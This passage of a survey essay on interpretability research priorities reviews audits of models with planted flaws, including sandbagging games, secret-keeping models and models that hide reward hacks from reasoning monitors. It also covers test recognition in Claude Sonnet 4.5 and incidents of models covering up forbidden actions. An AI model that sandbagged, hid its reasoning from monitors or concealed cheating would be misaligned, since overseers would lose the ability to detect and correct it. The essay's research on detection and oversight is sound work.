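| User sampling, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any of those three without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools are all black-box. In text completion, the model continues raw text instead of answering a question. In user sampling, it writes the user's next message. In prefilling, the agent writes the start of the model's answer and the model has to continue it. These tools beat ordinary chat only when a helper model wrote many varied prompts for them. Without the helper, the agent often neglected them. It never used text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it.

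Tools that use a model's internals gave mixed results. Five such tools raised the average success rate from 40% to 47% on the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against admitting faults. On models with the stronger training, the tools lowered it by almost four percentage points. Steering towards honesty did badly partly because it often produced admissions of faults the models didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads.

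Some tools helped much more with particular models than their averages suggest. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, and the agent discovered this in one of 16 attempts with chat alone, eight with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an activation oracle. But it succeeded in 15 with each of two black-box tools. No internal tool helped with the models that flattered Anthropic's researchers. User sampling exposed these models because, when generating user messages, they wrote as users who claimed to work at Anthropic.

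Sometimes the investigating agent had good evidence but couldn't use it. One model cheated at impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected answers. A sparse autoencoder found features for competitive programming, but the agent still asked generic questions about puzzles and code. In such cases, a better agent may help more than a new method for reading the model's internals.

*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) also found that black-box tools did best. The researchers trained three kinds of models to keep secrets: a word the model hints at, an encoded instruction it follows, and the user's gender. A smaller model then had to guess the secret. When an investigator asked directly, prefilling and user sampling led to the right guess over 90% of the time in two of the three settings. Internal tools also helped in those settings,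 but less. A model can refuse to answer without using the secret, so its activations during a refusal may contain no trace of it, which limits any method that reads activations.

Human investigators found it much harder to detect sandbagging, in which a model conceals what it can do. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, by Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) from the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic, tested this with five models prepared by a red team. Two did badly on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did not sandbag but could have distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives.

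A blue team spent up to 160 person-hours on the five models and classified only one correctly. It missed one sandbagging model and judged all three innocent ones to be sandbagging. Coin tosses would do at least that badly about 19% of the time, so the result does not show that the methods are worse than guessing, but they clearly weren't reliable. Much of the error came from misleading transcripts and prompting experiments. Probes for deception flagged one sandbagging model on many tasks, but the red team's distractions also triggered them in innocent models.

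In a second phase, the blue team could train the models. Training on one correct demonstration from a test was enough to restore the sandbagging models' full performance. But it sometimes also improved models that weren't sandbagging, so the team still classified only two of five correctly. Taylor and colleagues recommend this kind of training for removing sandbagging, even though it is imperfect for detection.

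This game is more informative about detecting deception than most others because it includes innocent models. Sheshadri and colleagues mention an earlier game in which three of four human teams found a model's hidden objective, but they did not also have to clear innocent models. *AuditBench* has no innocent models either, and it allows ten guesses. Its success rates measure how well an investigator finds a flaw that is certainly there, whereas a developer checking a new model doesn't know whether it has one.

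### Are behaviour and written reasoning enough?

These games support the sceptical view that developers can learn what they need from a model's behaviour and the reasoning it writes before its answer. The best tools in both *AuditBench* and the game about secrets used only text. Google DeepMind's interpretability team calls monitoring written reasoning surprisingly helpful and faithful, especially on the most complex tasks.

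The same team warns that this could easily break, and a Google training run from 2026 shows how. A penalty for reward hacking, which means earning a high score by cheating, accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent during training, but solutions with signs of hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

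If those signs track the number of hacks, every 100 hacks at the start became about 126. Silent hacks rose from 11 to 46, while those the model mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. Someone reading the reasoning would have seen slightly fewer hacks and concluded that the problem was shrinking. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This was one small run, separate from any production model, but the comparison makes the penalty the likely cause.

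Developers can avoid such penalties, as Google does, but written reasoning may become less informative anyway. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also cites OpenAI's finding that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The case for relying on text alone is therefore stronger for the models in the games than for the most capable models.

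Other sceptics doubt that interpretability can ever detect deception reliably. No current method accounts for everything a model computes, so finding no deception may only mean that researchers examined the wrong part of the computation. Google DeepMind's team, which has moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering, accepts that interpretability does poorly on completeness and precision.

The difficulty is worse for rare events. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 involves deception, and a probe catches 95% of those cases but also flags 1% of honest conversations. It would raise about 100 false alarms for every real case. An alarm would therefore not be proof of deception, but the probe could still be a good first filter. Probes take little compute because they reuse activations the model has already computed, and a slower method could then examine the flagged conversations.

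In *Aligning AI Through Internal Understanding*, Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025) argue instead that tracing mechanisms can expose deceptive reasoning that behavioural tests overlook, and that interpretability should therefore be a design principle for AI. However, they offer mostly arguments rather than new experiments, and they concede that mechanistic methods don't yet scale well to the largest models. The paper also promotes their employer's own explanation method.

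The sceptics are right that no current method can certify a model as honest. Lindsey says even the internal monitors Anthropic already uses are not reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. But investigators can still gather evidence from a model's internals about a single suspicious incident and compare it with the model's behaviour and written reasoning. Because these checks tend to fail in different ways, agreement between them is stronger evidence than a good result from any one.

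### Finding unknown flaws without labels

In 2022, Räuker and colleagues called for methods that uncover failures nobody thought to look for. Several now exist, including sparse autoencoders, activation oracles and natural language autoencoders.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) try a simpler method that uses a model's ordinary neurons. They choose neurons based on the text that activates them and what they contribute to the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword searches did, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models.

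There is now considerable work on these methods, so anyone arguing for more has to show what they add to varied prompting. In *AuditBench*, the methods usually added less than the best black-box tools. But those tools had an advantage, because half of the models had learned their behaviour from text describing it. Asking such a model to continue raw text can lead it to repeat those descriptions. When a helper model wrote the prompts, text completion succeeded in 87% of attempts on the easiest models.

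On models trained on demonstrations and given the stronger training against admissions, no tool of any kind beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Rare triggers would be even harder to find, since varied prompts might never include one. Researchers therefore lack a method that works where varied prompting fails, which is a narrower gap than a missing type of method. Models on which varied prompting fails are the place to look for one.

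### Following a model through training

Behavioural tests can't always show whether a repair worked, because a model that has lost some knowledge may give the same answers as one that still contains it. Shone and Dunlap examined public models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the training methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. If a particular input can bring the knowledge back, a developer who relied on the models' answers would be badly misled.

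Comparing two versions of a model also narrows the search for unknown flaws to whatever changed. One method in *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* uses only the weights. It subtracts a reference model's weight matrix from the fine-tuned one and keeps the strongest component of the difference:

W(tuned) − W(reference) ≈ s · u · vᵀ

Here u and v are directions and s is the size of the change. This isolates planted behaviours because fine-tuning concentrates its effects in a few directions.

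Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, readable part of a model, which may make their models easier to audit than ones whose flaws emerged over a long training process. This is a reason to doubt the results. Ordinary training makes thousands of changes at once, and the strongest component may have nothing to do with the flaw.

Two snapshots also don't show why a trait became common. Flattery might spread because it earns reward itself, or because it tends to appear in helpful answers that earn reward. In the first case a developer should change the reward, but in the second this may not be enough. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for measuring which pressures make traits more common during reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards. Its measurements concern how often traits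 occur, so researchers would still have to connect them to changes inside the model.

Searching training transcripts takes fewer resources than studying a model's internals. Google DeepMind's team had language models search Gemini 3 Pro's reinforcement learning transcripts for strange behaviour, and found signs that the model recognised tests. The team reasons that any behaviour reinforced at this stage probably appeared in some transcript. This is a strong argument against devoting heavy resources to internals at every stage of training. It is weakest for changes that leave little trace in text, such as the rise, during Google's run, in hacks that the model did not mention.

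Work comparing models before and after training is growing quickly, but methods that track internal changes throughout training seem much scarcer. Outside researchers can do little about this because developers rarely release intermediate versions of their most capable models.

### Explaining agents on long tasks

Most methods discussed so far explain a single pass through the network, which produces one token. An agent that works on a task for hours makes many passes, and each depends on text that earlier passes produced. Google DeepMind's team calls research on models that reason at length "extremely neglected".

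Much of the difficulty arises because a model usually picks each token partly at random. Gradients can't pass through a random choice, and if a researcher edits one sentence of the reasoning, everything after it may change.

One solution is to treat sentences as the units of analysis. Researchers let the model continue many times from just before a sentence and many times from just after it, and compare how often it reaches a particular answer:

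importance = P(answer | text including the sentence) − P(answer | text before it)

If the model reaches the answer in 40 of 100 continuations from before the sentence and in 85 of 100 from after it, the sentence's importance is 0.45. The standard error is about 0.06, so 100 continuations would be too few to reliably detect a sentence that shifts the result by only a few points. A record with 500 sentences would need about 50,000 continuations. For an agent, each continuation might also involve running programs or sending messages, so researchers would have to simulate the environment.

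In many cases, reading an agent's detailed record of its actions and reasoning will be enough, and a sceptic could argue that written reasoning is most faithful on complex tasks. But Lindsey describes incidents in which models attacked real people's systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions, and says that investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" at the time. A record of actions can't always settle this, especially if models write down less of their reasoning.

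The evidence that this area is neglected is one team's judgement from about a year ago, not a count of papers. Anthropic has since put significant effort into investigating such incidents. But the obstacles come from how these models work, and existing methods don't easily apply to them. Of the three kinds of missing method, this one can most plausibly be called a neglected design.

### Testing on realistic flaws

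Realistic test models may matter more than any single method, because researchers use test models to decide which methods work. The way they plant a flaw in a model can change which methods seem to work. In an early version of their study, Cywiński and colleagues trained some models on little besides the secrets the models were meant to hide. This biased the models' activations towards the secrets and made tools that read those internals look unrealistically good at finding the hidden word. After the researchers added ten times as much unrelated chat to the training data, almost no method worked when an investigator asked about the word directly.

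*How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) argues that a test model should keep the original model's abilities, and that its reasoning and activations should look natural. All eleven earlier projects it reviews measured the planted behaviour, but none fully reported whether the model could still hold a normal conversation. Sheshadri and colleagues did check whether theirs had become worse at following instructions.

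Some test models are visibly damaged, which can make a useful tool look bad. In one published set, models apply a hidden rule to decide whether to buy a car. Their training had taught them to answer only "yes" or "no", and they could no longer explain a decision when asked. Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of these models by a method that compares preferred and rejected answers, which restored much of what they had lost. In the models that recovered most, reading activations through the vocabulary also improved most at revealing the rule.

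Wang and colleagues also planted medical biases in a small Llama model, such as recommending lower doses for Asian patients, and had an AI agent audit 163 versions. All three internal tools helped the agent find the racial bias, but steering towards honesty made the age bias harder to find. Models with the racial bias showed more signs of it in their activations when they had kept more medical knowledge, whereas models with a gender bias showed fewer signs when they were better at conversation. Realism affects the results, but not in a consistent direction.

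One way to make test models more realistic is to mix a trained model's weights with the original ones:

W(mixed) = (1 − q) · W(original) + q · W(trained)

One model's age bias stayed about as strong at q = 0.8. The model's medical accuracy kept recovering as q fell further, but at q = 0.6 the bias became too weak to count.

However, nobody has settled what realism requires. Cywiński and colleagues needed unrelated chat to remove an artefact from the activations. Wang and colleagues advise against adding unrelated chat without a specific reason, because it made the written reasoning less natural in all six of their comparisons. They also warn that researchers could optimise for the realism measures they used without making the models more realistic, and that they found only a correlation between realism and successful audits.

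Real incidents avoid the problem of artificial training, but researchers don't know for certain what caused them. They can still test an explanation by its predictions. If a model added a vulnerability because it misread an instruction, a clearer instruction should stop it. If it was scheming, its behaviour should depend less on how clear the instruction is and more on the chance of being caught. Internal tools have already failed an easier version of this test, predicting how edits to ordinary prompts would change a model's behaviour. Passing the test on real incidents would be much better evidence for a method than another success on a planted flaw.

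## How should research portfolios respond?

A research portfolio is the division of people, money and computing power among lines of research. Methods for long tasks, ways of following a model through training, and more realistic test models would all need resources that now go to other work. A gap map can suggest what to add to a portfolio, but not what to cut.

### Where effort goes now

Arb Research publishes an annual *Shallow Review* of technical AI safety. The interpretability section of the 2025 edition, *White-box safety (i.e. Interpretability)*, counts the papers under 14 agendas:

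| Agenda | Papers |
|---|---|
| Sparse coding, including sparse autoencoders | 44 |
| Reverse engineering | 33 |
| Other | 19 |
| Activation engineering (steering) | 15 |
| Learning dynamics during training | 14 |
| Structure of representations | 13 |
| Data attribution | 12 |
| Lie and deception detectors | 11 |
| Monitoring concepts | 11 |
| Extracting latent knowledge | 9 |
| Comparing models before and after fine-tuning | 9 |
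| Human inductive biases | 6 |
| Causal abstractions | 3 |
| Pragmatic interpretability | 3 |

The counts add up to 202, and the top two agendas account for 38% of that total. No agenda is specifically for research on agents doing long tasks, though some of the 19 papers under "other" may concern them.

These figures are rough. Arb Research spent only about two hours on each entry, used only public information, and admits that it mostly captures "legible work on legible problems". Each paper also counts once, whether it took a student a month or a company team a year, so the counts don't show where money and computing power go.

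A low paper count can also reflect how the review divides the field. Pragmatic interpretability has only three papers, tied with causal abstractions for the fewest. The review defines it as using simple tools such as steering and probes on safety problems, but many papers on steering, lie detectors and concept monitoring do much the same thing. Together with pragmatic interpretability, those agendas have 40 papers, nearly as many as sparse coding. A funder who chose pragmatic interpretability because of its low count would be responding to the review's categories rather than to a lack of similar work.

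### How popularity affects the choice of method

Popularity also shapes which methods people use. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 16 of the 34 respondents (47.1%) said they had chosen a method partly because it was popular, while ten cited rigorous research. With so few respondents, the true share who choose methods partly for their popularity could be anywhere from about 30% to 65%. Respondents could give several reasons, so some may have cared about both.

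Choosing a popular method can be sensible when people have little other basis for deciding. Together, the respondents had used 40 different methods, including 16 for feature attribution. Eight said they hadn't known which method to choose, and 15 hadn't known how to check the quality of an explanation. A popular method at least has documentation, and other users have had time to find its bugs.

Publishing a method for a neglected design may therefore not be enough to fill the gap. If nobody maintains usable software for it, practitioners will probably keep using the methods they already know.

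Researchers already put most of their effort into inventing methods. Of the 617 conference papers that Moshkovitz and colleagues analysed, 77% proposed a new method, 17% proposed a new way to evaluate explanations, and 11% included a user study. Only 11% formally defined any goal for an explanation. A researcher who uses a gap map to justify another new method adds to the most common kind of contribution.

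### Why neglect is a weak reason to invest

The usual argument for neglected research is that the first people to work on something find the easiest results. A small model shows how far this argument goes. Suppose two lines of research share 100 units of effort, and each has logarithmic returns, so that every doubling of effort adds the same amount of value. Line A is three times as valuable as line B:

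total value = 3 ln a + ln b

Here a and b are the units of effort in each line. If A has 90 units and B has 10, the next unit adds about 3/90 = 0.033 in A and 1/10 = 0.1 in B, so B deserves more. The best split is where the two returns are equal:

3/a = 1/b, so a = 75 and b = 25

Even here, neglect doesn't justify equal shares. A 50-50 split gives a total value of 15.6, compared with 15.8 at the current split and 16.2 at the best one.

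Suppose B has only a 20% chance of being feasible. Its next unit is then worth 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 on average, which is less than the 0.033 from A. The best split becomes about 94 to 6, so B already gets too much effort despite being neglected. B should get more effort only if its chance of being feasible is above one in three. A gap map can't provide that probability, because a cell may be blank due to how it was defined, the cost of the work, or coincidence.

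A small test of B can be worthwhile even when a large investment isn't. Suppose using one unit from A for a test would show whether B is feasible. Taking that unit from A loses about 0.03. If B is feasible, moving to the 75–25 split gains about 0.37, so a 20% chance of feasibility gives an expected gain of about 0.07. If B isn't feasible, its 10 units can go to A.

The model is wrong about completely empty lines of research, because its formula makes the first unit of effort infinitely valuable. It also assumes that early effort is the most productive, but some research may be worth little until it is nearly finished. For example, a map of 90% of an AI model's computation could still miss a hidden flaw in the other 10%.

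### Theories of dividing scientific labour

A funder can choose how to split a portfolio, but most researchers choose their own topics. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, the philosopher Philip Kitcher (1990) asked whether a community of such researchers would divide itself sensibly among competing approaches.

Suppose ten researchers can try two approaches to the same problem. As long as at least one person works on it, approach A has a 60% chance of success and approach B has a 20% chance. If everyone picks the approach that is more likely to succeed, all ten choose A and the community's chance is 60%. If somebody also tries B, and the two chances are independent, it rises to 68%:

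1 − 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.68

Kitcher's surprising point was that a desire for credit can bring this about. If the people on a successful approach share one unit of credit, ten people on A can each expect 0.06, while the first to switch to B can expect 0.2. The second to switch can expect 0.1, which is better than staying. A third would expect less from switching than from staying, so the group settles with eight people on A and two on B.

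In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), Michael Strevens defended the custom of giving all the credit to whoever makes a discovery first, since society gains little from a second discovery of the same thing. His argument fits interpretability less well, because promising results on sparse autoencoders repeatedly disappeared when someone tried a stronger baseline. A second team that checks a finding may therefore add more than the team that reported it, yet it gets little credit under the priority rule. The argument also depends on people being able to tell when an approach has succeeded, and interpretability researchers often can't agree on that.

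Evidence from biomedical chemistry suggests that researchers left to themselves are too cautious. In *Choosing experiments to accelerate collective discovery*, Rzhetsky and colleagues (2015) modeled the field as a network in which molecules are nodes and studies of how two molecules relate are links. Unstudied pairs resemble the empty cells of a gap map. Using millions of papers and patents from 30 years, they found that researchers mostly added links around molecules that were already important, and grew more conservative over time. That strategy supported steady careers but was inefficient for science as a whole. In simulations, taking more risks and publishing failed experiments made discovery much faster. The size of the effect may not carry over to interpretability, because a new kind of explanation is harder to test than a pair of molecules.

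### Practical tasks, foundations or full explanation?

Google DeepMind's interpretability team recommends that researchers start by picking a goal that would help make advanced AI safe, then a proxy task, which is a measurable problem on today's models that would show progress towards that goal. The team advises trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting, probes or reading the model's written reasoning, and designing something new only if these fail. It also supports curiosity-driven research, but limits this to a fixed period, ideally two weeks. If no proxy task has emerged by then, the researcher moves on.

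The team's main example is a pre-release test of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic found that the model's rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%, but mostly because it had become better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction for test recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They had obtained the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. Some of the 8% may be a side effect of this steering rather than behaviour that the model was suppressing.

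Google DeepMind also cites its own experience with sparse autoencoders, which it spent much of 2024 studying. The team measured progress by how accurately a few features could rebuild the activations, but nobody knew how small the error had to be for the features to be useful. The team believes it would have progressed much faster by measuring usefulness on tasks. It later cut back the work because the benefits didn't justify the field's level of investment. It also warns that proxies can mislead. A lie detector might do well on a benchmark by catching statements like "I should lie now" but miss real strategic deception.

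Moshkovitz and colleagues want researchers to put foundations first. They propose a checklist for papers on explainability:

- a precise definition of what the explanation is for;
- claims that an experiment could refute;
- a test of faithfulness that matches the goal;
- a concrete application;
- an evaluation with users in the intended setting.

One objection is that deep learning made great progress before anyone had a theory of it, so interpretability might too. They reply that anyone could see deep learning's predictions improving, whereas explainability has no such clear signal of progress. This is a good reply, but in their survey, 26 of the 34 respondents said explanations had helped them at least moderately, even though the foundations were missing. That figure may overstate the benefit, because people can be enthusiastic about explanations they misread.

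In practice, the two positions are close, because on both views researchers should decide what would count as success before building a method. They differ on whether this requires a definition or only a good task, and for most projects a task is quicker to find. Moshkovitz and colleagues also aim their criticism mainly at methods claimed to help users, and exempt research that studies model internals for scientific understanding.

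That exemption covers much of the work on full explanation. The argument for this work, as Arb Research describes it, is that someone who understands a model's mechanisms could predict its behaviour in new situations, change its goals safely and audit it with high confidence. The review classifies reverse engineering as preparation for the worst case and steering as preparation for an average one. Judging methods by tasks on current models may therefore undervalue reverse engineering, because those tasks mostly favour methods that are already somewhat useful.

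Google DeepMind's team lists several obstacles to full explanation besides the errors of sparse autoencoders. For example, when a researcher disables one component, others may compensate and hide what it did. The team still calls full explanation "one bet among several" and wants work on it to continue, but to be judged by its results on tasks. Gao and colleagues have met that standard once with their sparse models, when they used a circuit for counting brackets to correctly predict that ordinary models would fail on long lists.

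For years, Anthropic's interpretability team was the best-known group pursuing full explanations of models. In December 2026, Lindsey announced that the team's priorities had shifted substantially over the past year, towards work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. This includes monitoring for misalignment that a model doesn't put into words, and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. The team continues some basic science on how models represent problems and generalise.

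Two leading teams have now reached similar conclusions, but both work for companies that release frontier models and need answers about the next one, so their conclusions are not independent. Their agreement also weakens the case for copying them, because Google DeepMind's advice was about the marginal researcher (the next person to choose a topic), whose best choice depends on what everyone else is doing. With both teams concentrating on nearer-term work, people outside the companies have more reason to work on full explanation than they did a year ago.

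### What if trying a cell becomes cheap?

All of these positions assume that researchers' time is scarce. Suppose a trial of an untested combination takes a researcher five weeks and a success would be worth 50 weeks of work. The trial is then worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 10%. If an AI agent reduces the time required to the equivalent of half a week, the threshold falls to 1%, and many more untested combinations become worth trying.

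In *Mechanist*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to sort about 13,000 papers and blog posts on the mechanisms of AI models by object of study, application and method of analysis. Their system can then look for sparsely studied combinations as possible research directions. Other agents turn ideas into experiments, run them with a library of 32 methods, and check the results.

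The resulting gap map is much larger than any survey in the earlier sections, but it has familiar weaknesses. Three people checked 100 records and found over 90% of them accurate. At 90% accuracy, the chance that both papers in a two-paper cell belong there is about 81%. The system also left unclear attributes blank and excluded papers that weren't in English. Both choices can make a combination look less studied than it is.

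In one of two main evaluations, Wang and colleagues tested Mechanist's ideas by having it, the coding agent Claude Code and an earlier system called AI Scientist each propose ten hypotheses in four areas. All three used the same underlying model. GPT-5.6 Sol, rather than human reviewers, scored the proposals for novelty, impact and testability, and Mechanist came first.

The test of Mechanist's experiments is stronger. For each of 16 recent papers, each system received only the main claim and had to design and run an experiment to check it. Three human experts scored the attempts. Mechanist averaged between 83% and 92% on the four aspects they assessed, about 9 to 13 points above Claude Code. On the safety papers it scored 67%, against 48% for Claude Code. Its lead over the other systems was larger with human judges than with language models, which suggests that the experts noticed methodological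 errors that the models missed.

Neither test shows whether sparse combinations are good places to look. Removing the graph made the hypotheses less varied, but more varied hypotheses are not necessarily better. A fairer test would compare how often experiments support ideas from sparse combinations and ideas from crowded ones.

Mechanist's discoveries give mixed hints about whether filling gaps in a table of methods is a good way to find new results. In one, a model trained to give unsafe laboratory advice wrote answers, a language model filtered out the unsafe ones, and a second model learned from the rest. The filter may have missed some mildly unsafe advice. The second model gave unsafe answers to 48.6% of questions that included images, compared with 18.3% when an ordinary model had written the training data. Earlier research had shown that traits can spread through neutral data of a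 single type, so this discovery is much like filling a neighbouring cell in the table. Mechanist also found separate attention heads for reporting facts and for reporting what someone else believes. That distinction came from psychology, and no table of interpretability methods would have supplied it.

### Can models choose what to try?

When experiments are easy to run, the difficulty shifts to choosing them and judging the results. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests how well models choose between proposals for AI safety research. A language model wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals on which the researchers had strong preferences.

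The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' preference on 60% of the pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Guessing would usually score between 40% and 60% on a test of this size, and nearly all the models scored in or near that range. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance even though they were among the best models on general tests of AI agents, so strong general ability doesn't guarantee good judgement of proposals.

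Researchers also found the task hard, and their preferences agreed only 53% of the time before discussion. Agreement rose to 68% after discussion among those who felt strongly confident, and reached 77% only when Baig and colleagues kept pairs with a large difference in scores. Fable 5 also did better, at 69%, on pairs whose proposals addressed different questions. Choosing between topics may therefore be easier for models than choosing between two plans for the same topic.

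Suppose a large automated search produces 1,000 untried combinations, ten of which are good designs, and treat the benchmark scores as the accuracy of a yes-or-no judgement. A judge who is right 60% of the time would approve six of the ten good designs and 396 of the others, so only 1.5% of the approved ideas would be good. At 77% accuracy, the share would be 3.3%. Testing every idea with an experiment that is right 95% of the time would raise it to 16%. When experiments take few resources, running a reasonably accurate one on every idea is better than asking anyone to predict which ideas are good.

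Other benchmarks point to a more specific weakness. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six models the literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models proposed the same tasks and methods as the researchers but rarely the same concrete approaches, and more context or more proposals helped little. In *The Tasteful Agent* (2026), 14 models averaged about 51% on choices between research paths. Their scores on engineering choices ranged from 36% to 58% depending on the type of choice, so research choices weren't always harder.

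Matching human choices doesn't make a model right, since the humans may have missed better ideas. But Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, found that when models disagree with a paper's authors about what to do next, the models' preferences partly overlap. If many laboratories let similar models set their agendas, the field could become less varied, the opposite of what Kitcher recommends.

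A measurement by Wen, Ma and Liang (2026), in *Priced Guidance*, makes it possible to estimate how much a gap map contributes to a research idea. A model tries to reconstruct the idea of a recent paper by asking multiple-choice questions, and first states how likely it considers each answer. A guide who knows the paper picks the right answer, and the model pays more if it had thought that answer unlikely:

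cost in bits = −log₂(probability of the chosen answer)

If the model gave computer vision a 30% chance of being the field, learning that it is the field provides 1.74 bits of information. On 87 deep learning papers, the best single model, Claude Fable 5.1, needed a median of 69.9 bits. Combining three models reduced the median to 55.8 bits.

If all 24 cells in Zhang and colleagues' table seem equally likely, being told which one to work on provides log₂ 24, or about 4.6, bits of information. For the 160 cells in *FICNN*, the figure is 7.3 bits. A cell therefore provides roughly 7% to 10% of the information Fable 5.1 needed to reach a typical idea. The share would be higher for someone who already works in interpretability and doesn't have to be told the field. But most of the work is finding a concrete approach, which the models in *IdeaTaste* also did badly, so using a model to read a gap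 map automates a fairly easy part of the job.

### Rules for a funder, a laboratory and a researcher

No evidence here fixes the right percentage for any line of research, but it does support some rules. A funder should:

- Ask applicants to estimate the chance that their method is feasible, and to name the existing method it has to beat. In the example above, a neglected line with a 20% chance of working deserved less money, not more.
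- Pay for a short trial before a large programme, and require grantees to publish failures. A published failure is useful to the next person who finds the same blank cell.
- Fund tests, replications and software for existing methods. New methods already appear in 77% of conference papers on explainability, and many practitioners choose whatever is popular or easy to use.
- Keep some long-term work on full explanation alive outside the large companies, now that two of their leading teams have moved towards quicker results.
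- Let reviewers discuss proposals in pairs before they submit final scores, and give more weight to those who are confident. Both steps raised agreement in *TASTE*, although reviewers who agree can still be wrong.

A laboratory that builds frontier models should concentrate on work that outsiders lack the access to do, such as tracking a model's internals through training and investigating real incidents. It should try a simple baseline before a complex method, since a direction from one pair of prompts was enough to reveal hidden misbehaviour in Sonnet 4.5. Agents can run many of the experiments, but people should still check the designs, because in the evaluation of Mechanist, assessments by human experts showed larger differences in quality than those by language models.

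A single researcher can't spread effort over many lines of work and has more to lose from a bad choice. Before designing a method for an empty cell, the researcher should look for existing work under other names and write down an experiment that could show the idea is wrong. Two weeks is a reasonable limit for finding a task on which the method might beat a simple alternative. If the researcher doesn't find one, they should post a short note on why the cell is empty and try something else.
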